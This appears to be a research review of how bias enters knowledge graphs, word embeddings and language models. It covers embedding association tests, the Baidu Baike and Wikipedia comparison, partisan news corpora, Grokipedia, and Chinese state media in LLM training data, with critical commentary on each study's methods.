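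In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when software learns from a lopsided graph. A graph embedding assigns a list of numbers to every person, profession and type of link. In TransE, one of the simplest methods, the software adds a person's numbers to those for "has profession" and compares the total with the numbers for, say, "banker". A closer match gives a higher score to the claim that the person is a banker. Developers use such scores to guess facts missing from the graph.

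The team first tried comparing the scores of individual men and women, starting with Barack and Michelle Obama. The results were mostly noise. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female professions, although Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Using Donald and Melania Trump instead gave an almost entirely different list.

They then tried changing one person's numbers slightly to make that person "more male" as far as the embedding is concerned. If e stands for the person's numbers, the new numbers are

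e′ = e + α × (gradient of m with respect to e)

where m is the person's score for being male minus the score for being female, and α is a small step of 0.01. The bias of a profession p is the average, over all people in the graph, of

score(e′, has profession, p) − score(e, has profession, p)

A positive result means becoming "more male" makes the profession more likely. For TransE, the calculation reduces to α × (male − female) · p, where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The person's own numbers cancel out, so the noise from individuals disappears.

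On Wikidata, banker and engineer had some of the highest male scores, and nurse and "homekeeper" had some of the highest female scores. Other scores, such as the one for nun, follow from the definition of the job. The scores broadly matched the number of men and women in each profession, with some exceptions. Banker had a higher male score than priest, although Wikidata had 6,664 male and 280 female bankers, compared with 21,781 male and 270 female priests. The team could not identify the reason, because the numbers representing each person depend on many links at once.

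Group size explains another of Fisher and colleagues' exceptions. The embedding treated "publisher" as a Jewish profession relative to African Americans, although the graph contained 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers. They present this as a bias that counting would miss, but counting publishers as a share of each group shows the same association. The graph had 1,588 people with Jewish ethnicity and 16,280 African Americans, so publishers made up about 1 per cent of the first group and 0.1 per cent of the second.

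Kraft and Usbeck report that later researchers could not use this measure to compare different types of embedding. Researchers can use it to rank professions within one embedding, but not to tell whether one embedding is less biased than another.

In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das and Soni (2025) compared how accurately a classifier could recover men's and women's occupations from graph embeddings. For 21 countries and regions, they hid the occupations of half the people in each job and trained embeddings on the rest of the graph. With TransE, one of four embedding methods they tested, the classifier recognised 90 per cent of men's true occupations and 86 per cent of women's. The gap was nine percentage points with the newest method, and another method had no gap.

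Within single countries, the team found larger differences for some jobs. In France, Germany and Spain, for example, the classifier did better for men in engineering and medicine. However, an occupation could qualify with only two men and two women, so some of these results may be due to chance. One method grouped Spain, New Zealand and South Korea with the Global South, so the pattern of bias does not divide the Global North from the Global South as neatly as the team concluded. The grouping may also partly reflect how many people and occupations Wikidata records for each country.

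### Graphs extracted from language models

Since 2024, researchers have also built large graphs by questioning a language model. They ask it for facts about one subject, then do the same for every new name in its answers. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, inspected GPTKB v1.5, which contains 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An earlier version of the graph appeared in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) and a later one in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026). For comparison, *FactNet* (2026) reports recent figures for a graph that takes its facts about people from human-edited sources.

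| Graph | Source of the statements | Female entries per 100 male |
|---|---|---|
| FactNet, 2026 | Human-edited collections | 29 |
| First GPTKB, 2024 | Language model | about 190 |
| GPTKB v1.5, 2025 | Language model | 116 |
| GPTKB 2.0, 2026 | Language model | 49 |

The ratio of women to men in Wikidata, which is edited by people, has barely changed. Kraft and Usbeck's survey gives older figures of 70 per cent men and 20 per cent women, which is the same ratio of 29 women to 100 men. The graphs from language models first had more women than men, and later more men than women.

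Ghosh and colleagues interpret the high share of women in v1.5 as a sign that the model's developers had worked against gender bias. It may also reflect reporting bias, since the graph states a gender for only about 22 per cent of its people and the model may have mentioned gender more often for women. Stereotypes about particular jobs remained, with 39.5 female nurses for every male nurse but only 0.38 female software engineers for every male one. An overall balance between men and women is therefore weak evidence that a graph is free of stereotypes. Americans were also overrepresented, making up 31.5 per cent of the recorded nationalities compared with 4.3 per cent of the world's population.

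### Definitions, categories and free associations

None of these counts shows whether is-a statements are more or less prone to stereotypes than other links between words. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) compared three kinds of network. The first linked about 12,000 words to the first responses that came to volunteers' minds, such as "doctor" to "hospital". The second linked words to those in their dictionary definitions. The third linked words through categories, synonyms and opposites, such as "doctor" to "medical professional". The definitions and categories came from WordNet. The team also prompted two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to produce all three kinds.

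One study measured gender stereotypes by giving a starting word, such as "woman", some activation and letting it spread along the graph's links for a fixed number of steps. It then compared, for example, how much activation reached "nurse" from "woman" and from "man". The test used five pairs of starting words and 172 stereotyped words about traits, professions, home and career, and arts and sciences.

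In the human networks, free associations had the strongest stereotypes on all four topics, and definitions and categories had much weaker ones. This would fit with people learning stereotypes as loose associations, since being male is not part of the definition of a doctor. The language models had no consistent pattern. Their categories also overlapped heavily with their free associations, partly because the models gave answers like "table" when asked for the opposite of "chair".

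The human result is encouraging for concept graphs, but the difference may come from careful editing rather than from the type of link. Thousands of volunteers supplied the free associations, while trained lexicographers wrote the definitions and categories. If editing explains the difference, the result would not extend to a graph like Microsoft's, which takes its is-a statements from phrases anyone can write on a web page, like "extremists such as land reformers". Even the edited categories were not neutral. Words stereotyped as female and words stereotyped as male were both more closely connected to the male starting words than to the female ones. Abramski and colleagues suspect this is because WordNet also has a sense of "man" that means all human beings. The results for language models may not apply to larger or newer models, and different prompts could have produced different results.

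### The missing audit of web-extracted is-a graphs

There appears to be no published audit of social or political bias in the Microsoft Concept Graph or any other large is-a graph extracted from web pages. Microsoft Research checked whether sampled pairs were correct and asked four people to rate how typical the members of ten concepts were. Neither test covered how the graph describes social groups.

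The closest substitute is *StereoKG* (Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues, 2022), a much smaller graph designed to collect stereotypes. Its developers searched Reddit and Twitter for wordings such as "Why are Germans" and "Germans are so", and obtained 4,722 entries about five nationalities and five religious positions, including atheism. About half the entries on atheists and on the French were negative, compared with 21 per cent of those on Germans. These figures don't show what people generally write about each group, because "Why are they so" tends to introduce a complaint. The developers also had to hide the groups' names from their sentiment program, which tended to mark statements about atheists as negative simply because they contained the group's name.

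StereoKG provides some evidence about what repetition means. Three student annotators rated 50 entries that the software had found only once and 50 that combined several similar posts. On average, they had heard of 13 per cent of the single entries and 29 per cent of the repeated ones. They also found the repeated entries somewhat more believable, rating them 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.17 for the single entries. This fits the idea that a count partly measures how widely a belief circulates, although the panel was very small.

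Anyone could carry out a basic audit of Microsoft's graph with the public file. An investigator would choose comparable terms, such as nationalities or the names of rival political movements, and list every concept that the file gives for each. Raters would mark the concepts as neutral, flattering or derogatory without seeing the term. If n(x, y) is the file's count for "x is a y", the derogatory share of a term x is

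D(x) = Σ n(x, y) over derogatory concepts y / Σ n(x, y) over all concepts y

This is the sum of the typicalities of its derogatory concepts. Raters of political terms should come from opposing camps, and the investigator should publish each camp's results separately.

Several features of the data could mislead the investigator:

- **Direction.** The copy in the Netzschleuder catalogue omits the direction of each link, so a reader cannot tell which of two terms is the category. The audit would need Microsoft's original format.
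- **Capital letters.** The terms in that copy are in lower case, which combines Turkey with the bird and Polish people with furniture polish.
- **Small counts.** The graph has only about two links per term on average. If a term has 20 extractions and three are derogatory, its share is 15 per cent, but without two of those sentences it would be about 6 per cent. Microsoft Research found that its own estimates of whether a claim was true were unreliable when there was only one piece of evidence.
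- **Near-copies.** The Probase team removed duplicate sentences before extracting pairs, so exact copies of a slogan should have counted once in that version. Variations would still count separately, which may explain the high counts for "free rich company datum".

Such an audit could show that the graph describes one group more harshly than another, but it could not identify the source of the difference, because the file does not record where its contents came from. ConceptNet does record this, so an audit could separate, for example, Wiktionary's regional labels from volunteers' opinions, but Mehrabi and colleagues reported only combined figures.

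Inspecting a graph can't show whether an application uses a biased entry. Gruet mentions Google, Siri and Alexa as products that use commonsense data, but doesn't trace any of their answers to ConceptNet or GenericsKB. A search engine might never look up "lawyer", or might discard every concept with a low count. An application can also be biased even when its embedding scores well on a bias test, so Kraft and Usbeck recommend testing the application itself.

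## Experiments that change the text and keep the classifier

An experiment can get closer to the cause of a label than inspecting a finished graph can. Researchers build a word labeller twice, with the same learning method and human labels but with word embeddings from two different bodies of text. If the two versions label a word differently, the difference must come from the text or the way the software processed it into embeddings, unless a written rule applies to only one version. The annotators can't be the cause, because both versions used the same annotations.

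Most experiments of this kind used word2vec (2013) or GloVe (2014), two methods for learning embeddings. Language models have since replaced them in many products, so the results are partly out of date. The few newer experiments apply the same design to language models, though mostly to tasks other than labelling words.

### The embedding association test

To compare embeddings, researchers first needed a way to measure whether an embedding connects a group with pleasant or unpleasant things. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted one from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. Embeddings have no reaction times,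 so the researchers used the similarity between words' lists of numbers instead. For a word w, a list A of pleasant words and a list B of unpleasant ones, the association is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. To compare two groups of words X and Y, such as flowers and insects, the test divides the difference between their average associations by the spread:

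effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The result lies between −2 and 2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

In GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect size was 1.53 for musical instruments over weapons, and 1.41 for names common among European Americans over names common among African Americans. Psychologists had found the same preferences in people, but their effect sizes aren't comparable to these because they measured variation between people, while the embedding test measures variation between words.

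Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of the occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that software cannot learn the meanings of words from ordinary language without also learning prejudices. The 2017 version in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped the word "necessarily" from the title.

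A large effect size means that the test separates the groups cleanly, but the gap between them may still be tiny. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows this with groups of one word each. Suppose the first word has an association of 0.012 and the second 0.010. The difference is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the effect size is 2, the maximum, even though the two associations are almost identical.

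The score is also a poor guide to how a finished product will behave. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared such scores with the behaviour of applications built on the same embeddings and found no reliable correlation. It also notes that the association test is sensitive to how common the chosen words are.

### One classifier with three sets of embeddings

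Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had predicted that a sentiment tool based on embeddings would score a sentence lower if an African American name replaced a European American one. In 2017, Robyn Speer built such a tool in the ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, making the most common choice at every step.

Speer downloaded a published list of positive and negative English words and GloVe embeddings for about 1.9 million words, learned from web pages. He trained a simple classifier on 90 per cent of the listed words to predict whether a word is positive or negative. It labelled 95 per cent of the remaining words correctly. A word's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being positive to its probability of being negative, and a sentence's score was the average of its words' scores.

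Speer then tried sentences that ought to be neutral. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, compared with 1.41 for "Chinese" and 0.39 for "Mexican". "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. The two name sentences share three of their four words, which narrows the gap between their scores. The names alone differ by about 10.8, roughly the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

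Speer added 800 neutral words to the training list and got much the same results. This bears on a possible objection that the classifier had no neutral category, so it had to rate every name as positive or negative.

Speer measured the problem by scoring lists of typically white, black, Hispanic and Muslim names and calculating an F-value, the variation between the four groups divided by the variation within them. A lower value means a name's ethnic group makes less difference to its score. Speer then replaced the embeddings and retrained the classifier on the same word list.

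| Embeddings | Main source | Correct on held-out words | F-value for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Web pages | 95.0% | 13.04 |
| word2vec | Google News | 94.3% | 15.57 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | ConceptNet and other embeddings | 97.5% | 3.81 |

The news embeddings did slightly worse than the web embeddings, so the problem wasn't limited to the cruder parts of the web. Numberbatch, ConceptNet's own embeddings, did much better, though some difference between the groups remained. The word list and the learning method were the same each time, so neither can explain the improvement.

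The results show that the labels depend on the embeddings, but not how much of the effect comes from the text alone. The three sets of embeddings differ in both text and algorithm, and Numberbatch had also gone through a debiasing step designed to weaken ethnic and gender associations. Speer also argued that Numberbatch's higher accuracy proves there is no trade-off between fairness and quality. That is encouraging, but the accuracy test only covered words with an obvious sentiment.

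Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the demonstration into a standard measure. They trained a similar classifier on the same list of positive and negative words, and used it to predict the probability that each of several nationalities or religions is a negative word. Dividing each probability by their total gives shares p₁ to pₜ for t groups. The bias score is

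p₁ · log(t · p₁) + … + pₜ · log(t · pₜ)

The score is zero if all groups have the same share of the negativity, and it grows as the negativity concentrates on a few groups. For four nationalities with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 0.45.

| Groups | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religions | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

ConceptNet's embeddings again had the lowest bias. Word2vec did far better than GloVe here but slightly worse in Speer's test, so a developer who picks the fairest embedding for names could get a poor one for nationalities. The score also ignores the overall level of negativity. Four nationalities with negative probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent get the same score as four with 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 per cent, although the second set would hardly affect a user.

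### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) came closer to changing only the text. It compared embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia with embeddings from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. Another team had already trained both sets with the same algorithm, word2vec.

China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015. Baidu Baike is available there and had 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which makes it attractive to developers who need a lot of Chinese text. Its editors must register under their real names, and the site reviews every edit before publication. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, its rules allow only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the protest movement of June 1989, the site returned an error.

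The researchers chose ten topics. They expected Baidu Baike to treat five of them less favourably than Wikipedia did, and five more favourably. For most topics, they started with one word, such as "election", and took the 50 most similar words from each embedding. Native speakers then removed the words that did not fit. The researchers used two pairs of word lists as attributes. The first came from research on Chinese propaganda and contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline. The second was a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words.

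The original association test compares two groups of words in one embedding. Yang and Roberts changed it to compare the same words in two embeddings:

effect size = (mean of s in Baidu Baike − mean of s in Wikipedia) / (standard deviation of s over both)

A negative value means Baidu Baike's embedding represents the topic less favourably. Two separate embeddings have different centres and scales, so the researchers first standardised both and kept only the shared words.

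The researchers then tested whether these differences affect labels. They labelled about 5,000 random Chinese news headlines by hand and used them to train three kinds of classifier: Naive Bayes and support vector machines, which are older statistical methods, and TextCNN, a small neural network. They trained one version of each with Baidu Baike's embeddings and another with Wikipedia's, then tested both on 12,628 other headlines that contained words from the ten topics. The main results leave out neutral headlines.

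In the table, the first two columns of figures are effect sizes, and the last two are average shifts in a headline's predicted label. Negative numbers mean that the Baidu Baike version was less favourable.

| Topic | Propaganda words | General words | Headlines, Naive Bayes | Headlines, TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
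| Election | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Denounced figures | −0.91 | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Praised figures | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The associations mostly went in the expected direction, but only four topics had statistically significant results in that direction on both word lists: democracy, social control, the Communist Party and the leaders the party praises. The result for freedom depended on the choice of words. On one list, freedom was closer to chaos and decline in Baidu Baike's embedding than in Wikipedia's, but on the general list there was almost no difference. The freedom topic was also broad, since it included "free market"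 and "free price" as well as "freedom of speech".

The two versions of each classifier were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. With Naive Bayes, the Baidu Baike version labelled 76.83 per cent of the headlines correctly and the Wikipedia version 76.29 per cent. One headline expressed the hope of Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan, that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human annotators and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive, but the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. The Wikipedia version made mistakes on other headlines, so overall accuracy was almost the same. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have seen no problem and might even have preferred Baidu Baike.

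The training headlines came from a general news platform, with categories such as sport, cars and entertainment, so probably few of them were about democracy. The classifier learned from ordinary news which parts of the embedding tend to be positive, and it labeled "democracy" according to which words were close to it in the embedding.

Stronger associations did not reliably lead to larger shifts in the labels. The Communist Party had the largest gap on both word lists, but its headlines shifted by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant for Naive Bayes and borderline for TextCNN. The shifts for freedom, democracy, elections and collective action were also much smaller with TextCNN, the most accurate classifier, than with Naive Bayes. When the researchers included neutral headlines, TextCNN's shifts on these four topics ranged from −0.03 to zero, and none was significant. They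 judged that their main conclusions still held, which is fair for Naive Bayes and for headlines about praised leaders, but the evidence that a better classifier would mislabel news about democracy is weak.

Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to place denounced figures such as the dissident Liu Xiaobo and the Dalai Lama closer to negative words than Wikipedia did. This happened with the propaganda list, but on the general list these figures came out more positive than in Wikipedia, by 0.50. The researchers think censorship left too little text about them for the embedding to connect them strongly with anything. To check, they counted the pages that link to each of 18 such figures. Wikipedia had more for two thirds of them, although Baidu Baike was 16 times larger.

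This explanation is plausible, and it matters to anyone trying to detect censorship from labels. Deleting only the friendly sentences about a person makes their name look worse, but deleting nearly everything may leave the name with a weak or arbitrary score, so a labeller could mark it neutral. The list of figures was also mixed, since it included Mao's widow Jiang Qing and other former party leaders, whom official histories discuss at length.

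Yang and Roberts admit that they could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias differ in other ways. Their editors know different things and are willing to write about different things. Some of these differences result from censorship. The block also affected Wikipedia, which lost about three million page views a day in 2015, and after an earlier block even users outside mainland China contributed less. Chinese Wikipedia may be the best available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but mainland editors writing without censorship might still have described democracy differently.

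They also compared Wikipedia with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and found similar differences. With Naive Bayes, the shift for headlines about freedom was −0.22, compared with −0.13 for Baidu Baike. This fits the idea that Baidu Baike's text partly follows the official line, but it doesn't show whether deleted sentences or added propaganda caused the differences. The same question arises for language models, whose training data can also include state media. A cleaner test of censorship would be to delete chosen sentences from a single corpus and retrain the embedding.

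### Left-wing and right-wing news outlets

Text can also differ by political camp without any censorship. In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) tried to use such differences to find loaded words automatically. They trained one embedding on about 101,000 articles from the left-wing HuffPost and another on about 81,000 from the right-wing Breitbart. They reasoned that the two outlets should use a loaded word in different contexts, so its lists of numbers in the two embeddings should differ more than those of a neutral word.

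Lists from separate embeddings can't be compared directly, so the team calculated a conversion that brings the HuffPost lists as close as possible to the Breitbart lists for the words both outlets use. They then measured the cosine similarity between each word's converted HuffPost list and its Breitbart list. A low similarity should mean that the two outlets use the word differently.

The results did not support the idea. The typical similarity was 0.56 for all shared words and 0.60 for words the team had picked as biased, so the biased words differed slightly less than average. Of the 1,000 words that differed most, 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. The team thought 172 of the remaining 554, or 31 per cent, could convey bias. There is no comparable figure for words that differed little, so it's unclear whether 31 per cent is high.

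Some individual findings were more promising. "Immigration", "welfare", "border" and "abortion" had noticeably different neighbours in the two outlets. "Nut" was close to foods in HuffPost and to words like "hater" in Breitbart. But the method flags any word that the outlets use for different subjects, and misses a word like "disgraceful" if both outlets use it the same way about different people. Spinde and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the result, including that there was too little text and that a small group of non-native speakers chose the biased words.

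In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) collected 520,798 articles from 47 American outlets and used four algorithms to train embeddings on liberal, neutral and conservative articles. They then measured bias about gender, ethnicity and religion with the association test.

The choice of algorithm often mattered more than the politics of the outlet. For the same conservative articles, the score for a preference for Christianity over Islam was −0.30 with word2vec and 1.18 with an algorithm designed to treat rare and common words alike. With the second algorithm, liberal articles scored almost the same, at 1.17.

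Word similarities in this study's word2vec embeddings had almost no correlation with human ratings, scoring between −0.02 and 0.07 on a standard test. Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that they had too little text, but Spinde and colleagues had reached 0.65 on the same test with far fewer articles, so something else may have gone wrong. A difference between two embeddings is meaningful only if both represent ordinary words well, and it is more convincing if it appears with several algorithms. Yang and Roberts used only one embedding algorithm, although they varied the classifier.

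### Newer experiments with language models

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) applied the design to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained each copy of the model further on left-wing or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit, then trained every copy on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. Only the partisan text differed between copies, and the team had filtered hateful passages out of it.

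As in the Chinese experiment, overall accuracy barely changed. On one hate speech dataset, the four partisan versions scored between 88.3 and 88.8 per cent. Their scores differed somewhat more when broken down by the group targeted. On hate speech against black people, the version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 per cent and the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts 88.0 per cent. On hate speech against Christians, the version trained on right-wing news scored 89.6 per cent and the one trained on left-wing news 87.8 per cent. These differences are small, but disagreement between annotators can't explain them, because all four versions used the same human labels.

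No one appears to have directly replicated Yang and Roberts's headline test with current language models. The closest newer experiment compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) took two sizes of the Qwen3 language model and trained one copy of each on Wikipedia articles and another on Grokipedia articles. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects, which removes one of the problems with the Chinese comparison. Each copy then debated political questions with simulated users, and other language models judged whether it accepted the users' arguments.

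| Model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The figures show how much more often, in percentage points, the model accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones. Training on Grokipedia removed nearly all of the gap in both models. This is good evidence that political text can change how a model evaluates what people write, but accepting an argument is a different task from marking a word as loaded. Wikipedia didn't necessarily cause the original gap, since the smaller model favoured left-wing users before the extra training.

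Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline either. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, but they also found that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians.

Another example changes the text given to an already trained classifier. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's sentences about an abortion law that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia's only reports the signing. A classifier for political text put the probability that the writer supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. "Pro-life" is a loaded term, which justifies some difference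 but not near-certainty. A critic of DeWine could also call him a pro-life advocate, and the classifier would probably treat that description as support.

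## Political text traced from training data to language models

Developers now often label text by asking a large language model instead of training a classifier on embeddings. A language model is trained in two stages, and a political slant could enter at either. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

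### Scripted news in Chinese web text

The most detailed study of the first stage is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six studies of text that the Chinese state writes or selects. The team includes Yang and Roberts, who compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

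The first study searched for copies of these articles in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. The software compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state articles. It counted a document as a match if the similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a level at which human checkers generally suspected copying.

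About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. It was highest for documents that mentioned the plenary sessions of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other websites. The team also points out that 1.64 per cent is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes copies of the state articles but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12.

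Companies don't disclose what they train their commercial models on, so the second study looked for traces of the state articles in the models' output. The researchers chose 1,000 20-word phrases that were especially typical of the state articles. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the output closely matched the remaining ten. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so they had probably seen the text in training. However, memorising a slogan doesn't necessarily make a model more favourable to the people who wrote it.

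### Retraining a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changes the training text, so it is the best evidence of cause. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued pre-training separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: the scripted articles, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and general web pages that didn't match the state articles. All the copies then received the same post-training in English. The team used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version without the extra Chinese text.

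After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text shifted the answers in the same direction but by less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The gap between scripted and unscripted state news is better evidence for the effect of scripting itself, since both covered similar events.

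The team trained models on 64,000 documents of each kind and published the answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on general web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The training also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

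The experiment shows that state articles can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much they have changed ChatGPT's or Claude's. The team added the articles at the end of the copies' pre-training, and models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The team got the same result with Llama 3.1, so the effect doesn't depend on one old model.

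### The same question in two languages

With commercial models, the researchers could change only the questions they asked. They reasoned that a model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should influence its Chinese answers more than its English ones. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, and nine research assistants compared them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8 per cent, close to chance, for other questions.

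In a larger test, language models judged the Chinese-language answer about China more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Each judge came from the same company as the model under test, but correcting the results with a sample of human ratings hardly changed them. The fifth study found the same pattern when it used real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the party.

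These two experiments vary the language of the question, so they provide only indirect evidence about state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even when no official has told them what to write. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the six studies together to make their case.

The sixth study, which is correlational, covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their main language's speakers, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to describe the government and leaders more favourably in the national language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is unlikely to arise simply because some languages sound more positive. But press freedom is also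 correlated with other factors, such as wealth and the amount of text online, and the study couldn't separate their effects.

The main tests date from November 2023 to early 2025, so the team has repeated several of them on newer models for the project's website. According to *Model Audit*, all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found the link with press freedom.

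The repeats left out every question that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6 per cent of the questions in the cross-national test and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so the models' results are based on different sets of questions. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. Part of that increase may come from the method, because the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and the scoring accepted a match anywhere in the output.

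### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked beyond China to measure how much state media training text contains. They used a list of state outlets that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and extracted every page from those outlets' websites in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text. This produced 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing repeats from different crawls.

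State media made up only 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025, but within that share, pages from outlets under government control rose from 39 to 93 per cent. The proportion first jumped in 2016, because the number of pages from controlled outlets in the collection more than doubled. It jumped again in late 2024, mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. A corpus can therefore lose independent reporting without censorship, because publishers don't want AI companies to use their work.

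These percentages depend on a judgement about who counts as controlled. The researchers applied ratings from 2025 to all years, and in those ratings the United States agency behind Voice of America had just changed from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the figure rose from 33 to 82 per cent, so the trend is much the same.

State media made up a far larger share of all pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. This makes Waight and colleagues' explanation more plausible for countries such as Turkmenistan, though a large share doesn't always mean propaganda. Independent public broadcasting, for example, supplied 7.7 per cent of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

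For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2 per cent, compared with the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different collections and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. A search by web address alone will miss most of the copied text.

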